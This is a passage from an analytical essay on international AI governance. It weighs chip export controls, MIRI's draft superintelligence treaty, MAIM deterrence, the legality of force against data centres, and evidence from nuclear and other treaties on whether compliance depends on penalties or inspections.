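### Chip controls in 2026

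The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, so some of the controls needed for enforcement already exist. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a "diffusion rule" that would have extended the controls worldwide. It would have let close allies buy freely, limited most other countries and shut out rivals. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May, before companies had to comply with it.

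The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argued that any replacement should keep some system of tiers, offer better terms to India, Israel and Poland, and do more to stop smuggling. It wanted to use chips as leverage in deals with states that had not taken sides. It warned that controls that were too tight would make American companies lose major markets, while dropping them for nearly every country but China would let large-scale smuggling continue.

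These controls rank countries mainly by their relations with the United States, so they are not conditional access as Trager and colleagues or O'Keefe imagine it. China could adopt the strictest AI safety law in the world and still not qualify for the best chips. A penalty gives a state no reason to comply if compliance does not end the penalty. Every country on the FATF's grey list, by contrast, has an action plan and a way to get off the list.

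In December 2025 Trump said the US would relax its controls and let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. But China may not want to rely on US chips. In 2025 its government discouraged companies from buying the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the controls. A country trying to build its own chip industry may prefer to spend money on domestic chips rather than depend on a supply that others can cut off.

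Some chips reach China anyway. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers had brought in between 10,000 and several hundred thousand in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s working together in one place, they could complete a training run of 10^27 calculations in about seven months. They are probably scattered among many buyers, which makes them less dangerous but harder to find.

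A company can also use chips it is barred from importing by renting them over the internet from a data centre in another country. On 16 November 2026, four years after the first chip controls, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on remote access by Chinese companies, according to CNAS's *Unpacking the Remote Access Rule* (2026).

China's own chips are the larger long-term problem. The official in charge of US export controls told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 advanced AI chips that year, when Nvidia was selling millions. China was therefore a poor alternative source of chips for anyone who wanted to train a frontier model. It is much better placed to supply models, because Chinese developers give away the weights of many of the strongest open models, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them.

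The value of q therefore depends on the use. It is still low for frontier training, so the threat of losing American chips is serious. For the ordinary uses that most governments care about, such as translation and office work, q may already be high enough that many states would lose little by staying out. O'Keefe wanted to reward states for joining with subsidised access to models, but that reward is less attractive when a good substitute is free.

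Conditional access should therefore work best on states that want frontier chips in bulk and cannot make them, such as the Gulf states. CNAS recommended continuing to build secure data centres with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, with safeguards to ensure that neither overtook the United States in computing power. Those safeguards would protect an American advantage. It is unclear whether the same governments would accept equally strict conditions on how they train and test models.

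A club that relies on American chips to punish violators has no comparable way to punish the United States. The Dutch and Taiwanese governments could in principle stop their companies from supplying the American chip industry, but both depend on American military support. The European Union could close its market to American AI models, but at great cost to its own businesses.

### Whether such clubs are fair

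Critics object that these clubs make weaker states obey rules that stronger states wrote. The G7 and a few other mostly rich countries started the FATF, but Lagarda and Verastegui found that the losses from grey-listing fall mainly on emerging and developing economies. They cite Azinge-Egbiri and colleagues, who argue that listing can trap such countries in cycles of superficial reform at real economic cost. Trager and colleagues concede that a small club of aligned countries would have less legitimacy and that other states would be less willing to follow its standards.

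No state has a general right to another's chips, and under the reasoning of the Lotus judgment a government may refuse to sell them unless it has accepted a rule that requires it to. Members would also be protecting themselves, since a dangerous model can do harm far from the country that built it. But even when withholding chips is legal, other states cannot consent very freely to a group's rules if that group controls the whole supply of an essential technology.

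A better reply is to change the club's terms. Trager and colleagues would give states without frontier AI seats on the IAIO's board and offer them monitoring at low cost. They would start with a few members, but only as a step towards a wider agreement. If membership depended on a state's regulations and not on its alliances, any excluded state could join by changing its regulations. A club that worked this way would be hard to object to, and the Montreal Protocol came close to being one.

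Doing the same for AI would cost far more. Giving each of fifty poorer members 10,000 H100s, at an assumed $30,000 a chip, would cost $15 billion, excluding buildings and electricity. That is more than sixty times the ozone fund's first budget. Giving them access to chips over the internet would be cheaper, but they would have to trust the suppliers not to cut them off over an unrelated dispute.

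## The case for coercion against states that refuse

A state that can live without member states' chips and markets can ignore trade penalties and keep building dangerous AI. Supporters of coercion think this is unacceptable when one country's mistake could kill people everywhere. If sanctions failed, they would favor using sabotage or force to stop the project, whether or not the state had agreed to any rules.

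### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed something similar for nuclear technology in June 1946, when the financier Bernard Baruch presented a plan for international control to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, as it became known. Baruch's speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, license and inspect the rest, and have the sole right to research atomic explosives.

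International ownership would have made inspection easier. If the Authority alone could lawfully run dangerous plants, any such plant run by someone else would have been "an unambiguous danger signal", and inspectors would not have had to work out its purpose.

This part of the plan came from an earlier American report by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, Baruch added mandatory inspections and the threat of sanctions. He also insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto the punishment of a violator. He worried that a state that seized one of the Authority's plants might build a bomb within 12 months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret. Many delegates privately thought the veto clause "unrealistic", according to Time's *Faces to the Sun*.

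The two sides also disagreed about who should act first. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only once the controls were working. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, instead proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying existing stocks, as the American diplomat Smith reported in a telegram that month. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to admit inspectors while the United States still had the bomb, while the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm without knowing whether the Soviet Union was building one.

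The Soviet Union would not give up its veto. It abstained when the Baruch Plan came to a vote on 31 December 1946, objecting that the plan did not prohibit the bomb, according to a history by OSTI, the US Energy Department's scientific information office. It was also rushing to build its own bomb. Better terms might not have changed the result. Soviet documents in Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily consider an agreement possible or even desirable.

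Baruch wanted the power to punish violators without their consent, but he needed Soviet consent to create it. Once the Soviet Union refused, the United States could either use force or accept that it would soon have a nuclear rival. It accepted a rival, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949.

### An international monopoly on AI

Emery-Xu and colleagues consider reviving the idea of international ownership for AI. A single international body would control the most advanced AI development, and every country that followed its rules would share the benefits. The body might control the supply of advanced chips, so that nobody could build a transformative system without it.

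A monopoly would need less intrusive monitoring than a limit on each country's training runs. Inspectors would have to check that no one else had enough chips, but would not have to examine what every national data centre was training. If large economies such as the United States and the European Union pooled their resources, the body might also get so far ahead that others gave up trying to catch up. Such a lead would not help if a fairly modest AI could do great harm, for example by helping to make biological weapons.

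The body itself might seize power, or a group of states might capture it and shut out everyone else. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect poorer countries to be especially wary of this. They suggest that each training run could require digital keys from several major powers, or that the body could put its data centres where any major power could destroy them if it misbehaved. They think it is too soon to say whether a monopoly is more feasible than the alternatives.

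### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, wants to stop everyone from building it until researchers know how to do so safely, which could take decades. Under its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the halt.

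The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would need neither. The ban is strict even by 2025 standards. DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, two models that anyone could already download, each took at least four times the permitted computation to train.

States would also have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100s into monitored sites. Sixteen H100s were worth about $500,000 in 2025. At the speed assumed earlier, they would take about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one. But the draft cites an estimate that better algorithms reduce the computing needed for a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, the same chips could take a little over two months to produce a model as capable as one at today's upper limit.

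The treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods and more efficient chips. Officials would interview researchers, place auditors in high-risk organisations and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they see no other way to keep the computing limits effective.

States outside the treaty would face export controls on chips and the equipment to make them. MIRI's other version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, would go further and allow only members to own or operate chips that could lead to superintelligence. Under both versions, a member could leave with 12 months' notice but would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters, so leaving would not free it from the treaty's main restriction.

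A state accused of violating the treaty would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The treaty's council could then order an inspection, with access within 24 hours. If the council found a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions.

As a last resort, the draft would allow a member to take "Protective Actions", including cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any member with credible evidence could act on its own, against another member or a non-member, and the council would review the action afterwards. The attacker would have to explain its aims publicly and stop once the threat was gone, and it could not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members would promise not to retaliate.

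In the compliance condition, force raises L, the violator's loss. A successful attack before the project is finished also removes G, the gain from cheating. Such an attack works equally well against a state that never joined and so has no membership benefits to lose.

The plan depends on acting before AI can do much of the research on its own successors. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing models could do this. If they could, the coalition would have to monitor how people used existing models as well as who trained new ones. AI systems now do a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so a treaty signed today would probably need more intrusive monitoring than the draft describes.

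### Deterrence without a treaty

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) doubt that a voluntary halt would hold, because militaries want many of the abilities it would forbid. "Without the threat of force, treaties will be reneged," they write. They also reject a national race for superintelligence, because rivals would not wait for a winner to emerge.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to threaten to disable any project that aims at superintelligence. Rivals would have reason to stop it because the developer could either lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use it to dominate everyone else. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Rivals' responses would range from spying and covert sabotage to open cyberattacks and, in the extreme, physical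 attacks on data centres.

MAIM needs no treaty or consent. Hendrycks and colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position and only have to recognise it. The threat of attack could also encourage inspections, because rivals would be less likely to attack a state that showed them it was running ordinary AI services. Hendrycks and colleagues see the standoff as temporary, giving states time to agree on better verification.

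But unlike nuclear deterrence, MAIM requires a state to act before its rival succeeds, so the state must recognise a dangerous project while it is still unfinished. A nuclear power promises to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. Covert sabotage also makes a poor warning if the victim mistakes it for an ordinary software fault.

### Whether force would be legal

The UN Charter forbids states to threaten or use force against one another. The main exceptions are force authorised by the Security Council and self-defence, which Article 51 preserves "if an armed attack occurs". MIRI's draft relies on Article 51, arguing that superintelligence would be so dangerous and could arrive so quickly that states may have to act in self-defence before an armed attack occurs.

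Treating the training of a model as grounds for self-defence stretches the law a long way. Some governments and lawyers accept self-defence against an attack that is about to happen, but training a model is not an attack, and the state doing it may not intend one. Israel made a similar argument when it bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, saying it was acting to stop Iraq from building a nuclear bomb. The Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the strike.

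Members could agree in advance not to treat strikes on one another as aggression, but their agreement could not remove the rights of a state that never signed. The Charter also takes priority over other treaties where they conflict. The annotated draft admits that its writers are "not well-versed in international law". Its precedents include the sabotage of Iran's centrifuges and the 2025 strikes on Iran's nuclear sites. These show that states use force without the Council's approval, but not that they may lawfully do so. The draft also cites the sanctions on North Korea after it left the NPT, which the Council did approve.

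Small-scale cyber sabotage may not count as force, though it can still violate a state's sovereignty. Supporters could also argue that preventing human extinction matters more than obeying the Charter. But any state could make that argument about a rival's project and attack without first needing a court or council to agree.

### War and mistaken attacks

An attack on an American or Chinese data centre could start a war between nuclear powers, while an attack on one in a small country might not escalate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that MAIM risks military escalation. It adds that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes, which would be dangerously unstable.

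Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to fortify their data centres, much as the 1972 missile defence treaty kept the superpowers vulnerable. They also want each side to make clear in advance how it would respond, and to build large data centres far from cities. They doubt that physical attacks would be necessary.

These steps could make war less likely, but they would not guarantee that a state would carry out its threat. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. The United States attacked neither country, and a rival might reasonably expect similar restraint over AI.

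The attacker could also mistakenly strike a data centre that was following the rules. Suppose that one in fifty suspicious data centres is breaking the rules, and that intelligence agencies flag 90 percent of the violators and 5 percent of the innocent sites. Of 1,000 suspicious sites, they would flag 18 violators and 49 innocent ones, so an attack on a flagged site would hit a violator only about 27 percent of the time.

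Inspections would greatly reduce these errors, but a state that admits inspectors is already less likely to be attacked. The hard case is a state that refuses inspections, perhaps because it is hiding something unrelated. The annotated draft partly avoids the question of intent by assuming that any unauthorised AI development above its limits aims at superintelligence. That makes violations easier to identify, but it could expose a harmless project to attack for using too much computing power.

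### Agreement among the enforcers

A coalition can coerce a state without that state's consent, but it still needs the consent of its own members. The coalition MIRI proposes would begin with the United States and China, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt.

The two drafts differ in how the council orders an inspection. In the November 2025 version, the council starts with only the United States and China and must agree by consensus, so either country could block an inspection of itself. In the annotated version, a majority of a 15-member council decides, and no country has a veto. But the United States and China could each be outvoted on an inspection of their own military data centres, which would make them less likely to join. Baruch faced the same choice in 1946 between allowing a veto and making major powers less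 likely to join.

Scher and colleagues would start with transparency and other modest steps, and add stronger rules as governments became more concerned. They also suggest that the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's chips. These would make it harder for either country to leave an agreement and race ahead, but both governments would have to agree to install them.

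MAIM avoids the need for agreement by leaving each state to judge its rivals. Without a shared rule, however, one state may regard a project as ordinary commerce while another regards it as a bid for world domination. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to distinguish the two through transparency and coordination, which would again require some consent.

### How large the risk has to be

Sanctions may be worth trying against a moderate danger. Attacking another country requires much stronger assumptions, and MIRI's case depends on several:

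- Developers could build superintelligence fairly soon with something like current methods.
- It would have a substantial chance of killing everyone, whoever built it.
- Defences and ordinary regulation could not reduce the danger enough.
- A delay would give researchers a realistic chance of making it safe.

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) similarly breaks down the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It finds that the book argues much more fully for the danger than for a treaty as the best response or for enacting one now.

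The book claims that superintelligence built with current methods would cause human extinction. Scher and colleagues use a weaker premise, that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey that asked researchers at leading AI conferences how likely an extremely bad outcome would be if AI came to outperform people at every task. Thirty-eight percent put the chance at 10 percent or more, and the rest gave a lower figure.

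A simple calculation shows how much depends on this number. Let r be the chance that a project would cause extinction if left alone, s the chance that an attack would prevent it, and w the chance that the attack would start a nuclear war. If extinction would be k times as bad as the war, attacking reduces the expected harm only if

w < s × r × k

This leaves out the other harms of an attack, and including them would make the limit on w stricter. The figures below are invented and assume that an attack has an even chance of preventing the disaster.

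| Chance of extinction (r) | How much worse extinction is than the war (k) | Highest acceptable chance of war (w) |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 times | 25% |
| 10% | Equally bad | 5% |
| 0.1% | 5 times | 0.25% |
| 0.1% | Equally bad | 0.05% |

The calculation can justify a frighteningly high risk of nuclear war if the chance of extinction is 10 percent, but it rules out almost any attack on a nuclear power if that chance is 0.1 percent. The relevant r is also lower than the figures experts usually give, because those cover all future AI development and an attack stops only one project. If the target rebuilt its data centre within a year, or another country built a similar project, the attack would have reduced the risk very little.

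Hendrycks and colleagues rely on a weaker premise, because they expect rivals to act even against a superintelligence that its developer could control. But an attack on a controllable superintelligence would mainly protect the rivals' power and independence, which makes the danger to everyone else harder to justify.

Governments may not agree that the risk is as high as MIRI believes, even if it is. If they all accepted the danger, none would want to build superintelligence, and force would hardly be needed. But nobody could enforce a ban against the United States and China if those two countries did not accept it. MIRI's plan therefore works best if both are convinced and the states that remain unconvinced are weak enough to coerce.

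## How much treaties change what states do

The proposals for governing AI differ on whether an agency that cannot punish anyone can still change what states do. Lawyers and political scientists had much the same dispute about treaties in the 1990s, and researchers have since tried to settle it with statistics.

### Compliance without punishment

Chayes and Chayes (1993), in *On Compliance*, argue that states tend to keep their treaties even when punishment is unlikely. Governments have little time to reconsider old commitments, so officials usually follow the established rule. Treaties also tend to suit the states that negotiate them. For example, before the United States entered talks on the ozone layer, nine other government bodies had to clear the State Department's draft position. Chayes and Chayes add that officials feel obliged to obey the law, including treaties.

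According to the managerial theory of compliance, most treaty violations are not deliberate. A treaty's wording may be unclear, or a government may lack the means to carry it out. For example, a treaty to cut sulphur dioxide emissions by 30 percent binds governments, but power stations and cars produce the gas, so each government has to write regulations and find the money and expertise to apply them. The theory is called managerial because it treats a violation as a problem to manage. Its remedies are clearer rules, technical help and openness about what each state is doing. Chayes and Chayes consider sanctions costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

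They also admit that nobody can measure the general level of compliance, and ask how one would weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They offer their theory as a useful working assumption.

One of their own examples suggests the opposite. The 1972 missile defence treaty required certain radars to be on the edge of a country's territory. The Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres inside its border, and the United States did not react. Some observers thought this silence encouraged the Soviet Union to build its next radar, at Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border.

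### Easy promises

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accept that compliance is generally high but think this is because states mostly promise what they would have done anyway. They imagine a school board member who counts wrong notes at concerts and finds that orchestras with fewer rehearsals make no more mistakes. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, not realising that those orchestras have switched to easier music.

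Downs and colleagues call a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. Many arms treaties were shallow by this measure. SALT II, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1979, cut the number of missile launchers and bombers but allowed a 50 to 70 percent increase in nuclear weapons.

In their enforcement theory, deeper treaties need stronger penalties. They illustrate this with two countries that would each charge a 100 percent tariff without an agreement. If one breaks an agreement to cut tariffs, the other stops cooperating for a set number of periods. The threat of two periods without cooperation is enough to protect a 5 percent cut. As cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the reward for cooperating, so the punishment has to last longer. Even a permanent end to cooperation is only just enough to protect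 a cut of 37.19 percent, and no threat of this kind can sustain a deeper one. The exact figures depend on the payoffs they assume. In the compliance condition, a deeper treaty raises G, so d × f × L has to rise as well.

The best historical evidence Downs and colleagues offer comes from trade. Under the world trade rules before 1995, either party to a dispute could block a ruling, and members had authorised retaliation only once. The World Trade Organization, which came with deeper cuts in trade barriers, adopts rulings and permits retaliation unless every member objects. Downs and colleagues doubt that states would have accepted the deeper cuts without the stronger penalties. That is plausible, but states negotiated both in one package, so the timing alone cannot prove that the cuts depended on the penalties.

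They also dispute that most violations are innocent. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 was unusually ambitious, and its members cheated a good deal. Japan's cruiser Atago and Italy's Gorizia each exceeded their announced size by 20 percent, which is hard to attribute to unclear wording. Even the United States built two aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons under a 33,000-ton limit.

Some deep treaties had no strong penalties. The first START treaty, for example, cut the strategic warheads it covered by about 40 percent. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was disappearing, so a comparison with its earlier behaviour may exaggerate the treaty's depth. They may be right, but this kind of reply makes their theory hard to refute, because anyone can call a successful treaty shallow by saying its members would have acted anyway.

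They likewise note that most of the early cuts in CFCs came before states ratified the Montreal Protocol. But the studies they cite date from 1994 and could not assess most of the later phase-out.

### The selection problem

Nobody can observe what a treaty's members would have done without it. Comparing them with non-members does not settle the question, because states choose whether to join. Suppose 90 of 100 states sign a treaty against nuclear weapons and none of them builds a bomb, while five of the ten that stay out do. The treaty may have stopped some members from building one, or the states that signed may never have intended to.

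| | Only uninterested states sign | Some interested states sign and hold back |
|---|---|---|
| Members that never wanted a bomb | 90 | 80 |
| Members that wanted one | 0 | 10 |
| Members that build one | 0 | 0 |
| Outsiders that build one | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| States that would have built one without the treaty | 5 | 10 |
| States the treaty stopped | 0 | 5 |

A researcher who knew only which states signed a nuclear nonproliferation treaty and which built a bomb could not tell whether the treaty had done nothing or had halved the number of new nuclear states.

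Asking governments would not help much, because a state that wants a bomb has good reason to hide that. A government may also inherit a treaty it would not have signed. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a new leadership that wants nuclear weapons but fears that expelling inspectors would reveal its plans. Such a state fits neither history in the table, and the treaty restrains it only because an earlier government joined.

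### What the nuclear statistics show

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to reduce this problem in a 2016 study. They matched each NPT member in a given year with a non-member that looked similar on several measures, including its estimated likelihood of ratifying the treaty. They estimated the annual probability of pursuing nuclear weapons at 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

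Other results are less consistent. Of 13 statistical studies that Fuhrmann and Lupu reviewed, six linked the NPT to less proliferation, and the other seven found mixed results or no significant relationship. So few states have sought nuclear weapons that reclassifying a handful of cases can change a study's conclusion.

The main criticism of the matching study, acknowledged in the paper itself, is that matching can only account for what researchers can measure. Two countries may have similar rivals and industries while only one secretly wants a bomb. As CSIS notes, a hidden difference of this kind would have to be quite large to reverse the finding. The study is decent evidence that the NPT restrained some states. It is weaker evidence that inspections can restrain states without penalties, because NPT members also had to worry about US sanctions.

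Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, argues that US sanctions against nuclear weapons programmes mattered a great deal. According to Brown University's *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began such programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple have done so since. US legislation in the late 1970s made the threat of sanctions credible. Miller found that countries that depended more on the United States were more likely to go without nuclear weapons. South Korea and Taiwan gave up programmes they had already started, even though both faced serious military threats.

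Miller's *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) explains why the success of sanctions is hard to see. Since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes that were already under way, but the threat of them has deterred other states from starting. Suppose ten states are tempted to start a programme, the threat deters eight, and sanctions fail to stop the other two. The sanctions actually imposed would have a success rate of zero, even though the threat worked on 80 percent of the states. Selection can therefore make sanctions look less effective than they are, although it can make treaties look more effective.

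Other factors could also explain Miller's evidence. The NPT gained members over the same decades, and states that depend on Washington often have American protection, so they have less need for nuclear weapons. ISSF, an academic forum on international security, published a roundtable on Miller's later book in which Julia Macdonald called the argument about sanctions convincing. Another ISSF contributor wondered whether Congress could keep up such a policy amid partisan conflict.

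### The 2022 meta-analysis

Steven Hoffman, Mathieu Poirier and colleagues published a much broader study in 2022. According to Hoffman's account in Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*, they searched 11 databases, reviewed 24,096 records and found 224 quantitative evaluations of treaties. Only 82 gave enough detail to include in a meta-analysis. Poirier told Nautilus, in *Do International Treaties Work?*, that the analysis covered 53 treaties.

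The evaluations measured outcomes as different as trade flows, health and child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of uncertainty). This score shows how clearly an effect stands out from chance, but not how large it is. For example, a treaty that cut child labour by 20 percent, with a standard error of 10 percentage points, would score 2, and so would one that cut it by 1 percent, with a standard error of half a percentage point.

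The team found that trade and finance treaties consistently achieved their aims. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian matters, the sea and security had no significant effect in the intended direction. Some may have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, for example, was associated with more child labour.

Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that, among treaties outside trade and finance, enforcement mechanisms such as financial sanctions or expulsion were the only design choice associated with better results. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no measurable difference. They conclude that future treaties outside trade and finance are probably not worth the effort without an enforcement mechanism.

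The study is weak evidence against an AI agency that can only inspect and report, because it is a poor guide to arms control. It left out treaties between two countries, including SALT, START and other American-Soviet agreements that most resemble a possible deal between the United States and China. Few of its evaluations concerned security treaties. An effective treaty can also have a low Z-statistic if there are too few cases to measure its effect precisely. Oversight ranges from committees that read governments' own reports to inspectors inside nuclear plants, and the committees' results are little guide to what the inspectors can achieve.

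The finding on enforcement also has a selection problem. States that agree to penalties may already intend to comply, and states may refuse penalties on the subjects where they most want to cheat. Either way, treaties with enforcement mechanisms would look more effective even if the mechanisms had no effect.

Trade and finance treaties worked with or without an enforcement mechanism. This may be consistent with Downs and colleagues' view, although it seems to contradict it, because they suspected that decentralised penalties were the most effective kind. A country can often impose such a penalty by raising its own tariffs when another country breaks a trade promise, whatever the treaty provides.

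The timing of treaties' effects gives the managerial theory some support. Effects were largest when researchers measured them from a treaty's signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from its entry into force. Hoffman and Poirier infer that negotiations themselves change behaviour, through persuasion and public attention. But governments may sign when they have already decided to change, which would produce the same pattern.

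Smaller negotiating groups also did better, perhaps because large ones weaken a text until everyone can accept it. Environmental talks still have this problem. Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed* reports that a 2025 commentary in Nature blamed "institutional paralysis" for many meetings and decisions with little effect, and that UN talks on a plastics treaty collapsed that August.

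### When inspection reveals too much

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) explains why two rivals seldom agree to watch each other closely and threaten to resume their arms race at the first violation. Penalties are not all that matters, because an inspection that shows whether a base contains forbidden weapons may also show how to attack it. Inspections must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather use what it has learned than keep the agreement.

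Their model makes the first requirement precise. Leaving out the discounting of future gains, a state has no reason to cheat if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × D − k

Here S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race, and D is what the cheater gains from having a new weapon instead of being caught and punished. Trying to build the weapon costs k. λ is the chance that the attempt succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the other side notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded.

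With invented values of 30 for S, 100 for D and 2 for k, inspectors need at least a 50 percent chance of noticing if λ is 0.2. If λ rises to 0.3 because the weapon is quicker to build, they need about 90 percent. If inspections with more than a 70 percent chance of noticing would expose the inspected state to attack, both states can accept a deal on the slower weapon when the chance is between 50 and 70 percent, but no level of inspection satisfies both for the faster one.

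Coe and Vaynman tested this theory on the Cold War, the great powers' arms races between the world wars and Iraq's weapons programmes after 1991. These arms races account for almost 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the wars, governments limited large warships, which spies could see under construction, but could not agree to limit aircraft or armies. Inspectors could have checked limits on these, but Britain feared that they would discover how weak its defences were, and the First Lord of the Admiralty worried about revealing the "bareness of the cupboard".

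Monitoring technology can make an agreement possible. Talks on freezing American and Soviet missile forces failed in 1964, but the similar SALT I talks succeeded after satellites improved. In the 1980s both superpowers balked at "anytime anywhere" inspections for medium-range missiles. They later agreed to a sensor at a missile factory that could detect whether an outgoing missile was a banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles.

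Coe and Vaynman rely on what officials wrote and said at the time, which shows the officials' motives better than statistics can. But three sets of cases are too few to show how often this trade-off is decisive. The Soviet leadership also changed between the two rounds of missile talks, which may have mattered as much as the sensor. According to New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) gives domestic politics a larger role, arguing that uncertainty from leadership changes or social unrest can make arms control possible.

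Monitoring of the naval treaties also worked less well than Coe and Vaynman suggest. They say spies could catch any large excess over the limits, but Downs and colleagues cite a historian who found that the United States missed most of Japan's violations and, for domestic reasons, responded weakly to some it knew about. NIPP (2026), an American security think tank, claims that the United States is still usually reluctant to act on violations because it wants to protect the arms control process.

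### What carries over to AI

Most existing AI commitments are shallow. For example, leading companies already publish system cards, so high compliance with a promise to publish them would reveal little about whether states would follow a stricter rule. MIRI's proposed ban on training runs above 10^24 calculations would be very deep and, if Downs and colleagues are right, would need heavy penalties from the start.

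Belfield's plan for an agency that starts with modest tasks fits the managerial theory better. Chayes and Chayes think a loose agreement can lead to more serious cooperation. Downs and colleagues would expect progress to stop once cheating became worthwhile, unless penalties grew with the obligations. Governments could guard against this by agreeing on the penalties for each new obligation before it takes effect.

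Both theories probably describe some states correctly. A government with few AI specialists may fail to supervise its companies however much it wants to, and training its officials would help more than threats would. The United States and China have plenty of specialists, so if either broke a clear limit on AI training, a lack of expertise would be a poor excuse.

Miller found that threats of sanctions worked best on states that depended on the United States and had not yet started a nuclear weapons programme. China already has advanced AI and is trying to reduce its dependence, so it resembles the states that sanctions failed to stop. Threats are more likely to work on a country planning its first frontier AI project with imported chips. In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), Miller adds that civilian nuclear programmes make states easier to monitor and more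 vulnerable to sanctions. Large data centres full of foreign chips might have the same effects.

The success of trade treaties is weaker evidence for conditional access than it seems, because these treaties give their members more of something they want. An AI agreement that used trade penalties would require its members to give something up, so its purpose would be closer to arms control.

Coe and Vaynman's trade-off is probably severe for AI inspections. They expect it to be worst for capabilities that are small, quick to produce, similar to civilian products and close to other secrets. AI has most of these features, and a data centre may hold model weights, customers' files and military work on the same machines. A device that reports only whether a training run exceeds the limit would do the same job as the missile sensor, if engineers can make one that both sides trust. Coe and Vaynman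 also suggest a third party that reveals only whether a state is complying, which is a good argument for having an international agency carry out inspections instead of rivals inspecting each other.

Even perfect compliance with a treaty does not guarantee safety. Chayes and Chayes note that members of the international whaling convention fully obeyed its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high. A limit on AI training could fail in the same way if it were set too high.

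### A better test

To tell the two theories apart, researchers would need a record, made before states signed, of what those states were going to do. They could still make one for AI. Before an agreement took effect, independent forecasters could publish estimates of each member's chip purchases, largest training runs and safety testing, assuming there would be no agreement. Monitoring would then start on one fixed date and penalties on another, perhaps two years later.

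The managerial theory would gain support if states' behavior differed substantially from the forecasts once monitoring began. If it changed only when the penalties took effect, Downs and colleagues would seem to be right. States might comply early because they knew penalties were coming, so the test would be more reliable if some obligations never carried any.

Nobody can assign states to a treaty at random, but inspectors could choose at random which declared data centres to visit first. Every site would keep tamper-resistant records from the start, and inspectors would later compare the sites that had expected an early visit with those that had not. This would show whether inspections change how the companies running the data centres behave, but not what a government would do if it thought a secret project could give it a decisive lead.

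Detailed histories are more useful for that question because they sometimes reveal what leaders privately wanted. For example, captured recordings of Saddam Hussein's meetings show that he and his officials feared inspections would help his enemies overthrow him. American officials had taken Iraq's resistance to inspections as a sign that it was hiding weapons.

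## What happened when states refused nuclear inspectors

Three states have had disputes with nuclear inspectors that grew into international crises: Iraq, North Korea and Iran. All three had already joined the NPT and agreed to inspections. Their histories show how much such an agreement constrains a government that no longer wants to keep it.

### The IAEA's powers, step by step

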